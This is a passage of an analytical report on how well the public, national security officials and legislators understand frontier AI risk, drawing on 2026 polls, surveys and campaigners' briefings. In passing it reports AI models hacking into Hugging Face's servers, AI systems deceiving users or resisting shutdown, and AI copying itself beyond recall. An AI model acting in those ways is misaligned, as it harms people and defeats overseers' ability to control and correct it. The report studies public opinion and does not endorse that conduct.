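There is very little evidence on how many people could explain frontier AI risk correctly. The headline results of the main 2026 polls don't show what people think "superintelligence" means (the term usually refers to AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything), whether they know that leading companies are trying to build it, or whether they know how companies train their models.

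There is good evidence that the public is aware of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 78 percent said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. In a Gallup poll, 70 percent said they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. But respondents rated their own knowledge. About half of American adults use chatbots, and someone who uses one every day to draft emails may reasonably feel knowledgeable without knowing how it was trained to write. Earlier CBS News polling found that younger people report a good understanding of AI more often than older people do, but this too is self-reported.

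In February 2026, Pew asked for the first time what technology comes to mind when people think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) lists answers ranging from chatbots to smartwatches and science fiction. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people named robots or science fiction, according to a Pew chart. So most people probably don't picture AI as a metal soldier. But a first association is weak evidence of understanding. A person who says "ChatGPT" may never have heard of AI agents that work for hours unattended, and an engineer who builds warehouse machines might well say "robots".

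In June 2026, Pew also asked an almost factual question, whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 33 percent were not sure. Only about 2 percent did not answer Quinnipiac's question about human survival. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew counted "not sure" as an answer and people on the telephone may feel pressed to choose. But it is also easier to say how one feels about AI than to make a claim about it that could be wrong.

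That is one reason Rethink Priorities warns about "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about something they have hardly considered. Some of the public's beliefs do match the premises of the experts' argument. In 2023, 67 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. The survey did not measure whether they could explain why greater intelligence might be dangerous.

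Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press for its report on the AP-NORC poll that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". But the experts' account of loss of control does not depend on robots. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July entirely through software, and the AI agent that ran to the wrong place for its coin was not trying to hurt anyone. Someone watching for hostile robots might not recognize either case as a warning. Theusch may know more than one quotation shows, so a few interviews cannot replace a test of what the public knows.

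A basic test of public knowledge about AI would not be hard to write. It could include questions about whether engineers write the rules a chatbot follows or the program learns from examples, and whether any company has said it is trying to build AI more intelligent than people. It would need a "don't know" option and some allowance for guessing. If 60 percent of people answered a two-choice question correctly, and everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, only 20 percent would have known it, because half of the other 80 percent would have guessed right.

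Some researchers address the public's lack of knowledge by briefing respondents before asking for their views. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) tells them that AI could help bad actors attack energy grids or take control of weapons, and that some experts fear highly autonomous programs "could become uncontrollable by humans". It then tells them that other experts see these concerns differently. This is a fairer way to ask about policy than telephoning people and questioning them without any introduction. But the answers show what the public might think after a short briefing, which most voters have not had.

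### Polls paid for by campaigners

Groups that want stricter rules for AI also commission polls, and they have an interest in the results. They can choose the wording and emphasize the numbers that help them. Readers should check who answered such a poll and compare its results with those of independent polls that asked similar questions.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for the sample, which came from web panels. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. The larger margin suggests that AIPI weighted the answers heavily to make the sample match the electorate, and that the poll is about as precise as a random sample of 545 people. AIPI deserves some credit for publishing the larger figure.

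Roser left polls of online volunteers out of his comparison, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. People who click through a survey carelessly can make a rare belief look common. AIPI took account of whether respondents had passed attention checks, which should help. Careless answers also matter less for widely held views, since a few of them make little difference to a majority of 75 percent. Campaigners aren't the only ones who poll online volunteers, as YouGov and Rethink Priorities also did so in 2023.

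Three independent polls support the campaigners' most common claim, that Americans prefer caution to speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23 percent wanted them to go quickly even if that meant making mistakes. Both results are close to Quinnipiac's 81 percent.

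Independent pollsters can write leading questions too. Hardly anyone likes mistakes, so the Harris wording unfairly favored caution. Support for caution also drops when the cautious option is stricter. When Rutgers University in New Jersey polled people in August 2026, 59 percent chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 percent chose minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Only 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could check their safety.

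That gives a rough scale for judging a campaign poll. A finding that 80 percent of Americans want AI companies to be careful would match other polls, but a finding that 80 percent want a complete halt would probably be due to the wording or the sample. Polls on general statements need the most care, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a principle, even though a law based on it would burden somebody. One example is the February 2026 poll of Americans on a set of principles for AI by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of 2015 (FLI, 2026).

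### Party, age and sex

Democrats and Republicans differ more over what to do about AI than over how concerned they are about it. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. When AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans called it too fast. In the Annenberg survey, majorities in both parties said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the gap was 24 points, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans agreeing. The two parties gave similar answers when AP-NORC asked about keeping AI under human control.

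The gap on policy may be fairly new. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI then rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. The White House changed hands between those two surveys, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party, so these answers may reflect views of President Trump as much as views of AI.

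Some of the apparent difference between Democrats and Republicans could also be a difference between men and women. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that women made up 64 percent of the Democrats in its sample but only 47 percent of the Republicans. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that women are more likely than men to say AI is moving too fast. A table of results by party cannot separate the effect of party from that of sex.

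In 2023 men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Yet Rethink Priorities found that women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever be more intelligent than people. Women's greater caution therefore doesn't seem to have come from a stronger belief that AI would become extremely powerful. Perhaps they expected more ordinary harm, since they were also more pessimistic about whether AI would do more good than harm.

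Age is more confusing, because young adults use AI the most and have become the most negative about it. Gallup found that 47 percent of people under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. Pew found that 48 percent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. The gap was wider on extinction in 2023, when 60 percent of under-30s and 30 percent of people aged 65 and over told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity.

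Yet Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too quickly. Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, but also the least likely to expect extinction. Many older people may want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to human survival, such as fraud or a dislike of rapid change. That can't fully explain the age differences, because the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Whatever the explanation, a group's support for slowing AI is a poor guide to how many of its members fear a catastrophe.

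Using AI does not seem to make people much less worried about it. In 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Frequent users were probably younger, which might explain much of that difference. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

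### Outside the United States

In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew compared, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), so a worldwide estimate of concern based on American polls would probably be too high.

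That comparison is about daily life, so it doesn't show how many people in Britain, the European Union or China fear loss of control. A German who is relaxed about AI in the office might still think it could threaten human survival. Jain's American voters also show how much the answer can depend on whether a pollster asks about concern or likelihood. A fair comparison would need the same question, with the same answer options, carefully translated and asked at about the same time. In China, people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Evidence of that quality on frontier AI risk is scarce, so claims about which country's public is most alarmed by it deserve little confidence.

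## If most people are worried, why is there so little political pressure?

In September 2026, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, 1 percent gave an answer about technology. The second result probably matters more to politicians. Akehurst (2026) points out in *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?* that voters can hold any number of opinions but can prioritize only a few, and argues that their priorities influence politics most.

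### How low does AI rank?

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, "advancement of computers/technology" drew 1 percent in both August and September 2026, the same as the environment. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. Gallup (2026) interviews about 1,200 adults by telephone for each poll, so 1 percent is roughly a dozen people. Some of them may have been thinking of smartphones or data centres. Gallup may also have counted people who said AI was destroying jobs under unemployment, which also drew 1 percent. The number who named loss of control must have been tiny.

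An open question gives low figures because people have to think of the issue unprompted and ahead of everything else. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but the September answers added up to 133 percent, so the average person named only about 1.3 problems. With a direct question, the pollster names the issue, and people can call it important without leaving out other issues.

Other formats give figures in between. The table adds two NBC News results. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports the October figure, and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted.

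| Poll in 2026 | What people were answering | Subject | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Most important problem, in their own words | Technology | 1 |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3 |
| The Argument, May–June | Their two top issues | AI | 6 |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | AI data centres | 56 |
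| AP-NORC, September | Extremely or very important for the government | Keeping AI under human control | about 80 |

The subjects differ, so the format can't explain the whole range. Still, the staff who advise members of Congress seem to have judged AI by the low figures. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent of senior staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

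### Do people who expect a catastrophe rank AI higher?

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters gives a rough answer. Jain reports that 27 percent thought human extinction from AI likely and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves 2 percent who did both. So about 7.4 percent of those who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5.5 percent of other voters (4 in 73).

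On these figures, expecting extinction makes almost no difference to how people rank AI, but rounding makes that result uncertain. The 2 percent who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly is a small difference between two rounded numbers. If the exact numbers were 26.5 and 25.5, only 1 percent did both, and if they were 27.5 and 24.5, 3 percent did. The share who ranked AI highly could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent among believers, and from about 3 to 7.5 percent among everyone else. Believers might have been half as likely as other voters to rank AI highly, or three times as likely. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since 2 percent of the sample is only about 60 people.

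Even with the most favourable rounding, about 89 percent of the people who thought AI was likely to end humanity left it out of their top two issues.

The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in a century or so, but can't pay this month's rent, could put housing and wages first without being indifferent to extinction. Some of the 27 percent may also have formed their opinion during the interview. The result does suggest that persuading more people of the danger may add little political pressure by itself, but it isn't conclusive, because someone a campaigner has just persuaded might behave differently from someone who ticked "likely" in a poll.

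### Why does worry stay a low priority?

Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. For most industries, voters in the same poll opposed a ban on automation; the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries and areas, also found that daily experience shaped national concerns more than outside indicators did.

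But people can rank a danger low even when it could affect them personally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Yet unemployment and technology each drew only 1 percent in Gallup's September poll. Real incidents didn't have much effect either. In July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, Gallup's figure for technology was below half a percent. In August it was 1 percent, a change that could be a handful of people. The hack cost ordinary voters nothing, though, and one that emptied their bank accounts might have had more effect.

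Voters are more concerned about other problems. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October. In a July Pew survey of 3,554 adults, most voters wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about economic issues, specifically prices and affordability (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*).

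If people rarely name AI only because these problems seem more pressing, more should name it when the problems ease. Between June and July 2026, the share of people naming an economic problem to Gallup fell from 36 to 28 percent. The share naming technology stayed below half a percent, while the share naming immigration rose from 9 to 12 percent. One month of noisy data is a weak test, but it gives no sign that concern shifts to AI when economic worries ease.

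A feeling of powerlessness may also keep people quiet. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) says many people fear a catastrophe but think they can't make a difference. Wiblin disagrees, arguing that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, since only a few thousand experts know how to build such systems and a handful of factories make the chips. Wiblin cites no survey of how powerless people feel, but most Democrats and most Republicans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

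This better explains why people don't act on their worries about AI than why they give the issue low priority. Few Americans can do much about poor leadership in Washington or a war in the Middle East, yet they name both as problems in Gallup polls far more often than they name technology.

Even someone who believes campaigns work may leave the campaigning to others, because safer AI would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. The economist Mancur Olson set out this collective action problem in 1965. Suppose success is worth *B* dollars to Maria, a letter to her representative raises the chance of success by *p*, and writing it takes time she values at *c* dollars. If she thinks only of herself, she writes when *p* × *B* is greater than *c*.

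To use invented numbers, if *B* is $100,000, *p* is one in ten million and *c* is $20, the letter is worth one cent to Maria, so she doesn't write it. But if 300 million people would each gain the same cent, the letter is worth $3 million to the country. Even if everyone wants the campaign to succeed, they could all reason as Maria does and send nothing.

Working on AI safety is more likely to seem worthwhile to people who count the benefit to strangers, which may be one reason so much of the movement grew out of effective altruism. It is also more attractive when it brings a personal reward. AI safety fellowships, which can lead to a career, turn away most applicants, while a protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most.

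Olson's argument has limits. Saying "AI" to a pollster takes no effort, so a wish to save effort can't explain the 1 percent. Climate campaigners also work for a benefit everyone shares, yet there are far more of them than AI safety campaigners. Many people also vote, though hardly anyone would if everyone reasoned like Maria.

Distance and competition from other problems probably best explain why people don't rank AI highly. Powerlessness and the temptation to leave the work to others probably help explain why even those who do rank it highly seldom act.

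### Would a crisis change this?

In 1972 Anthony Downs, another American economist, described what he called the issue-attention cycle. As Akehurst summarises it, a problem at first worries only experts and activists. Then it suddenly becomes visible, and the public demands action. Eventually people see what action would cost, journalists get bored, and attention moves elsewhere. The laws and institutions created at the peak keep working after most people have lost interest.

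Gun policy in 2022 followed this course closely. In June, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters told Gallup (2022) that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. Four months later the figure was 38 percent. Congress had passed a gun law by then, so some people may have lost interest because they thought the government had acted.

If frontier AI risk follows the cycle, it will remain a low priority for a long time, rise suddenly after an alarming event, and probably fall again within months. Campaigners would have little time to turn attention into law, so it would help to have the law already drafted. Wiblin also expects future AI incidents to cause sudden increases in worry. But Downs's theory doesn't predict when the rise will come or which event will trigger it. The theory is also hard to refute, because an issue that has never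 drawn wide attention might still be in its first phase.

The fall in attention isn't inevitable either. The share of Americans naming an economic problem to Gallup rose from 22 percent in October 2007 to 86 percent in February 2009, during the financial crisis, and stayed above 50 percent until September 2013, as the economy continued to hurt people. Years of job losses from AI might similarly hold attention much longer than one spectacular hack, though voters might then demand protection for jobs and show little interest in the risk of losing control of AI.

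Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority. A country can change its laws after a school shooting, but relying on a crisis to prompt AI laws would be dangerous because the worst outcomes that safety researchers describe would leave nobody alive to pass them.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate change shows that many people can worry about an issue for years without making it a priority. Deiseroth (2026), in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, accepts that most American voters express concern about climate change but argues that the issue wins few votes. The evidence comes from an experiment by the 2035 Initiative at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which respondents chose between two imaginary candidates. The researchers randomly assigned whether each candidate treated climate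 and five other issues as a top priority, a priority or not a priority.

Making climate the top priority raised a candidate's support by 4.5 points, while affordability and healthcare raised it by three to four times as much. The 2035 Initiative concluded that politicians should lead with affordability but keep talking about climate. Deiseroth, a former head of the polling firm Data for Progress, replies that a candidate with a thirty-second advertisement has to choose one message, and that climate would be a poor choice. Both interpretations fit the results. Candidates can pass over a popular issue for a more popular one. This is likely to happen to AI safety too, although an experiment that included it might give a different result.

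Climate campaigners have more reason for hope in Europe. Climate became a prominent issue there in the late 2010s, and governments adopted many targets between 2019 and 2021. Attention then collapsed around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but many of the policies survived. In the summer of 2026, during wildfires and extreme heat, the share of voters choosing climate as a top concern doubled or nearly doubled in Britain, France and Spain, though it remained below its earlier peak.

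Two earlier hot summers had barely affected British opinion, and a YouGov poll in June 2026 also found little change. Akehurst thinks the difference was that the extreme weather lasted longer and there was less other news, so journalists kept covering it. If so, an AI incident will have to stay in the news for weeks to shift opinion, which may be why the July hacks barely showed up in Gallup's figures.

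AI safety has also never had a peak like the climate movement's from 2019 to 2021. In a quiet year, climate campaigners can defend existing targets and agencies, but most of what the AI safety movement wants is not yet law.

### What the data-centre votes add

Americans did put pressure on the AI industry on 3 November 2026. Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason counts two industry wins. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

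*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures opposed data centre development, and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. The towns that voted were not a random sample, since many had a local campaign, but they seem to have been fairly typical. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

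The voters' reasons had little to do with frontier AI risk. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on. Some voters may also have feared superintelligence, but we can't tell that from a yes-or-no vote on zoning.

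The contrast supports several of the earlier explanations. People can see a data centre, and they blame it for a monthly bill. Elsewhere, the cost of living pushes AI down people's list of concerns, but here it gave them a reason to act. They also had an obvious way to do so. In a city the size of Piqua, one resident with a petition is much more likely to change the result than Maria is with her letter.

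The votes also show that Gallup's question can miss political pressure. Only 3 percent of voters had called AI data centres the most important issue in October, yet opponents of the centres won nearly everywhere they got a measure on the ballot. People can act on an issue that isn't their top concern if they can vote on it separately. They currently can't do this with frontier AI risk, because a town can't hold a referendum on how OpenAI trains its next model.

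Data-centre restrictions might still slow frontier AI by accident. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. But companies could build elsewhere, and a town that blocks a data centre over its water supply has no reason to object to one in another state.

### Did AI decide any candidate races?

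Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger about data centres helped Democrats in key races, and Aronoff sees its influence in a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026). The anger probably helped Democrats in some races, but the evidence that it decided them is weak.

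Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "AI boosters" on its scorecard, and concludes that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. To support that conclusion, we would also need to know how many of the winners were boosters. If 87 percent of all Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters by chance.

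Exit polls have a similar weakness. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. But about three-quarters of all voters opposed one, so this group was bound to resemble the whole electorate, which favoured Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

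However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this may be because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have used those advertisements in places that were harder to win. Ruddock (2026) cautions in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that statewide victories rarely depend on one issue, and that voters that year were also angry about prices and corruption.

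The clearest effect on a politician came before anyone voted, when Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. Voters' anger may therefore have changed policy in Texas, whether or not it affected the election result.

Voters had much less to choose between on frontier AI risk. In Newsweek's scorecard, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close together on AI safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres. A voter who wanted stricter control of frontier AI could look for a sympathetic candidate, but could not reliably get it by switching parties.

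## How well do politicians and officials understand frontier AI risk?

A few specialists in government seem to understand frontier AI risk well, but most politicians and their staff probably couldn't explain it. The evidence comes mainly from people who work with them. Surveys of officials, like polls of the public, measure opinions and rarely test knowledge. Gaps in officials' knowledge may matter more than gaps in the public's, because voters have to rely on the government to understand the problem for them.

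### National security officials

The most relevant survey covers 111 American national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran it between 30 April and 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87 percent of the respondents work or have worked for the US government. They include former under secretaries and retired generals.

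IST invited 350 people, found through its professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered them $150 to complete the questionnaire. Nearly a third completed it, a good response rate for busy people. But 93 percent of the respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and IST was unlikely to reach officials who never think about AI, so the results describe the better-informed end of government.

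The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its own publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), presented 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. At least half of them had put the chance at 33 percent or lower.

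The respondents were much less worried about mass death than about losing control of AI. While 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of losing control within ten years, only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. The published figures fit two explanations. Respondents may have thought that AI could escape control without doing great harm, which is defensible, since a program that copies itself from server to server might be impossible to recall and still be mostly a nuisance. Or they may have had only a vague idea of what losing control would involve.

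IST also reports that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or 31 percent of the sample. About 25 of them put the risk above their limit. The other nine chose the same range for both, so some may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

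The open-ended answers are more informative about understanding, because IST asked respondents to name the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. They most often complained that colleagues underestimate how fast AI is progressing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that senior officials lack technical expertise and rely on companies to tell them what AI can do. Some thought the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others.

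These specialists are describing other people, and specialists in most fields think generalists are behind. Still, many of them have worked alongside the colleagues they criticise, so their complaints are better evidence than an outsider's impression. IST did not test anyone's knowledge but had respondents rate their own familiarity with AI. A test would also have to distinguish ignorance from disagreement. Several respondents rejected forecasts of human-level AI as a basis for policy, and someone who knows the subject well can hold that view.

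The survey closed less than a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted since.

### Legislators, local officials and federal staff

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

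A rise that fast probably came more from news coverage of AI than from anything officials had studied. Across the two surveys, 52 percent of respondents felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. This is the surveys' closest measure of knowledge, but like the public's ratings of its own knowledge, it measures confidence.

The local officials also had other risks in mind. Most expected more surveillance and misinformation by 2050. Many of the 72 percent who supported rules to keep AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" may have been thinking of biased hiring software. These results are dated, but they show that an official can easily support AI regulation without having a view on frontier AI risk.

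State legislators gave similar answers even earlier. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, under 2 percent, and Republicans were over-represented. Ninety-six percent supported careful management of AI, which politicians would be unlikely to oppose. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait.

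The same researchers studied debates over four sets of state AI rules. These debates are better evidence of understanding because legislators had to discuss a particular system. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, objected that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but unanimously passed a rule opening its documentation to the public.

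Chaney had understood a real problem with automated decisions, but the remedy suits a program whose owner keeps the workings secret. Publishing a frontier model's documentation would help much less, because even its developers don't fully understand how it reaches its answers. A legislator who learned about "black boxes" from cases like Idaho's could easily assume that AI companies understand their models and won't share the details.

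The largest survey covers federal officials' use of AI. The consultancy Penta Group polled 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. Axios doesn't report how Penta chose them. Six in ten used AI at least daily, and 27 percent said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. That made AI about as common a source as experts and web searches.

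Daily use of AI is weak evidence that officials understand its risks, as it is for the public. An official who asks a chatbot about AI regulation is also consulting a product of the industry that would have to comply with it.

| Officials surveyed | When | Number | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April–July 2026 | 111 | Forecasts, priorities and views of colleagues' understanding |
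| Local elected officials (Hatz and colleagues) | 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | Expected effects, support for rules and feeling informed |
| State legislative offices (Jacobson and colleagues) | December 2021 to early 2022 | 129 | Attitudes, support for rules and whom to consult |
| Federal policymakers and senior staff (Axios) | 2026 | 2,060 | Use of AI and sources of information |

In another survey, 57 percent of congressional aides favoured a combination of federal and state regulation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). This doesn't show how well they understand AI, because an aide could support or oppose that combination without knowing how a model learns.

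### What people who brief lawmakers report

The most detailed accounts of what legislators know come from ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by one of the group's policy advisers, describes meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85 percent of these lawmakers were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech.

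That percentage comes from the adviser's impressions, so the mistakes people made are more informative. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. Some people assumed that a system has to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

By February 2026 the same adviser had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) describes the parliamentarians' surprise on hearing that when an AI system deceives users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. This is the central point about loss of control. A politician who misses it will assume that a careless or malicious programmer made the AI dangerous, and will look for laws to punish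 that person.

García Martínez also quotes an American advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver, on meetings in Washington. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of the House didn't know that people can't simply read a large language model's inner workings. Two months later, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre was. A district director would be unlikely to need that explanation after the November 2026 ballots.

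Campaigners choose which stories to tell, and stories of ignorant lawmakers help them argue for funding more briefings. People who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI aren't typical either, though they may well know more than colleagues who did not reply. The accounts do match what IST heard from national security specialists, most of whom had different jobs and were not promoting briefings.

ControlAI asks the people it meets to sign a statement, and García Martínez treats a public signature as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the statement had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster. Members of an allied group wrote the analysis and declare a conflict of interest. The Westminster signatures are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7 percent of MPs had signed. Roughly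 half of the politicians ControlAI met who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting.

That is impressive for about three full-time advisers, but a signature is weak evidence of understanding. The statement begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true even if they are wrong about the risk. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A busy MP could reasonably accept all this on the experts' authority without being able to explain how an AI might acquire the wrong goal.

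The pattern of signing also suggests that signatures don't mainly reflect understanding. García Martínez reports that supporters became easier to win after the first 40 to 50, partly because existing supporters introduced colleagues. If MPs signed mainly because they understood the issue, the hundredth would have needed about as much explanation as the tenth. A short quiz before a briefing and again six months later would be better evidence of what MPs understand.

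Some supporters have also tried to change the law. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined by effects such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. The proposal is concrete and addresses the right problem, but ControlAI helped draft it, so it is hard to know how much of the thinking was the MPs' own. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that London politicians increasingly see AI as such a threat and that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the effort through ControlAI.

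Other parliamentary work on AI deals with quite different dangers. In July 2026 the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on allies for access to technology, a subject an MP could master without knowing anything about loss of control. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes similar advice given to MPs the day before.

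ControlAI has taken the same approach abroad. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices. The group also says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

### What lawmakers ask in public

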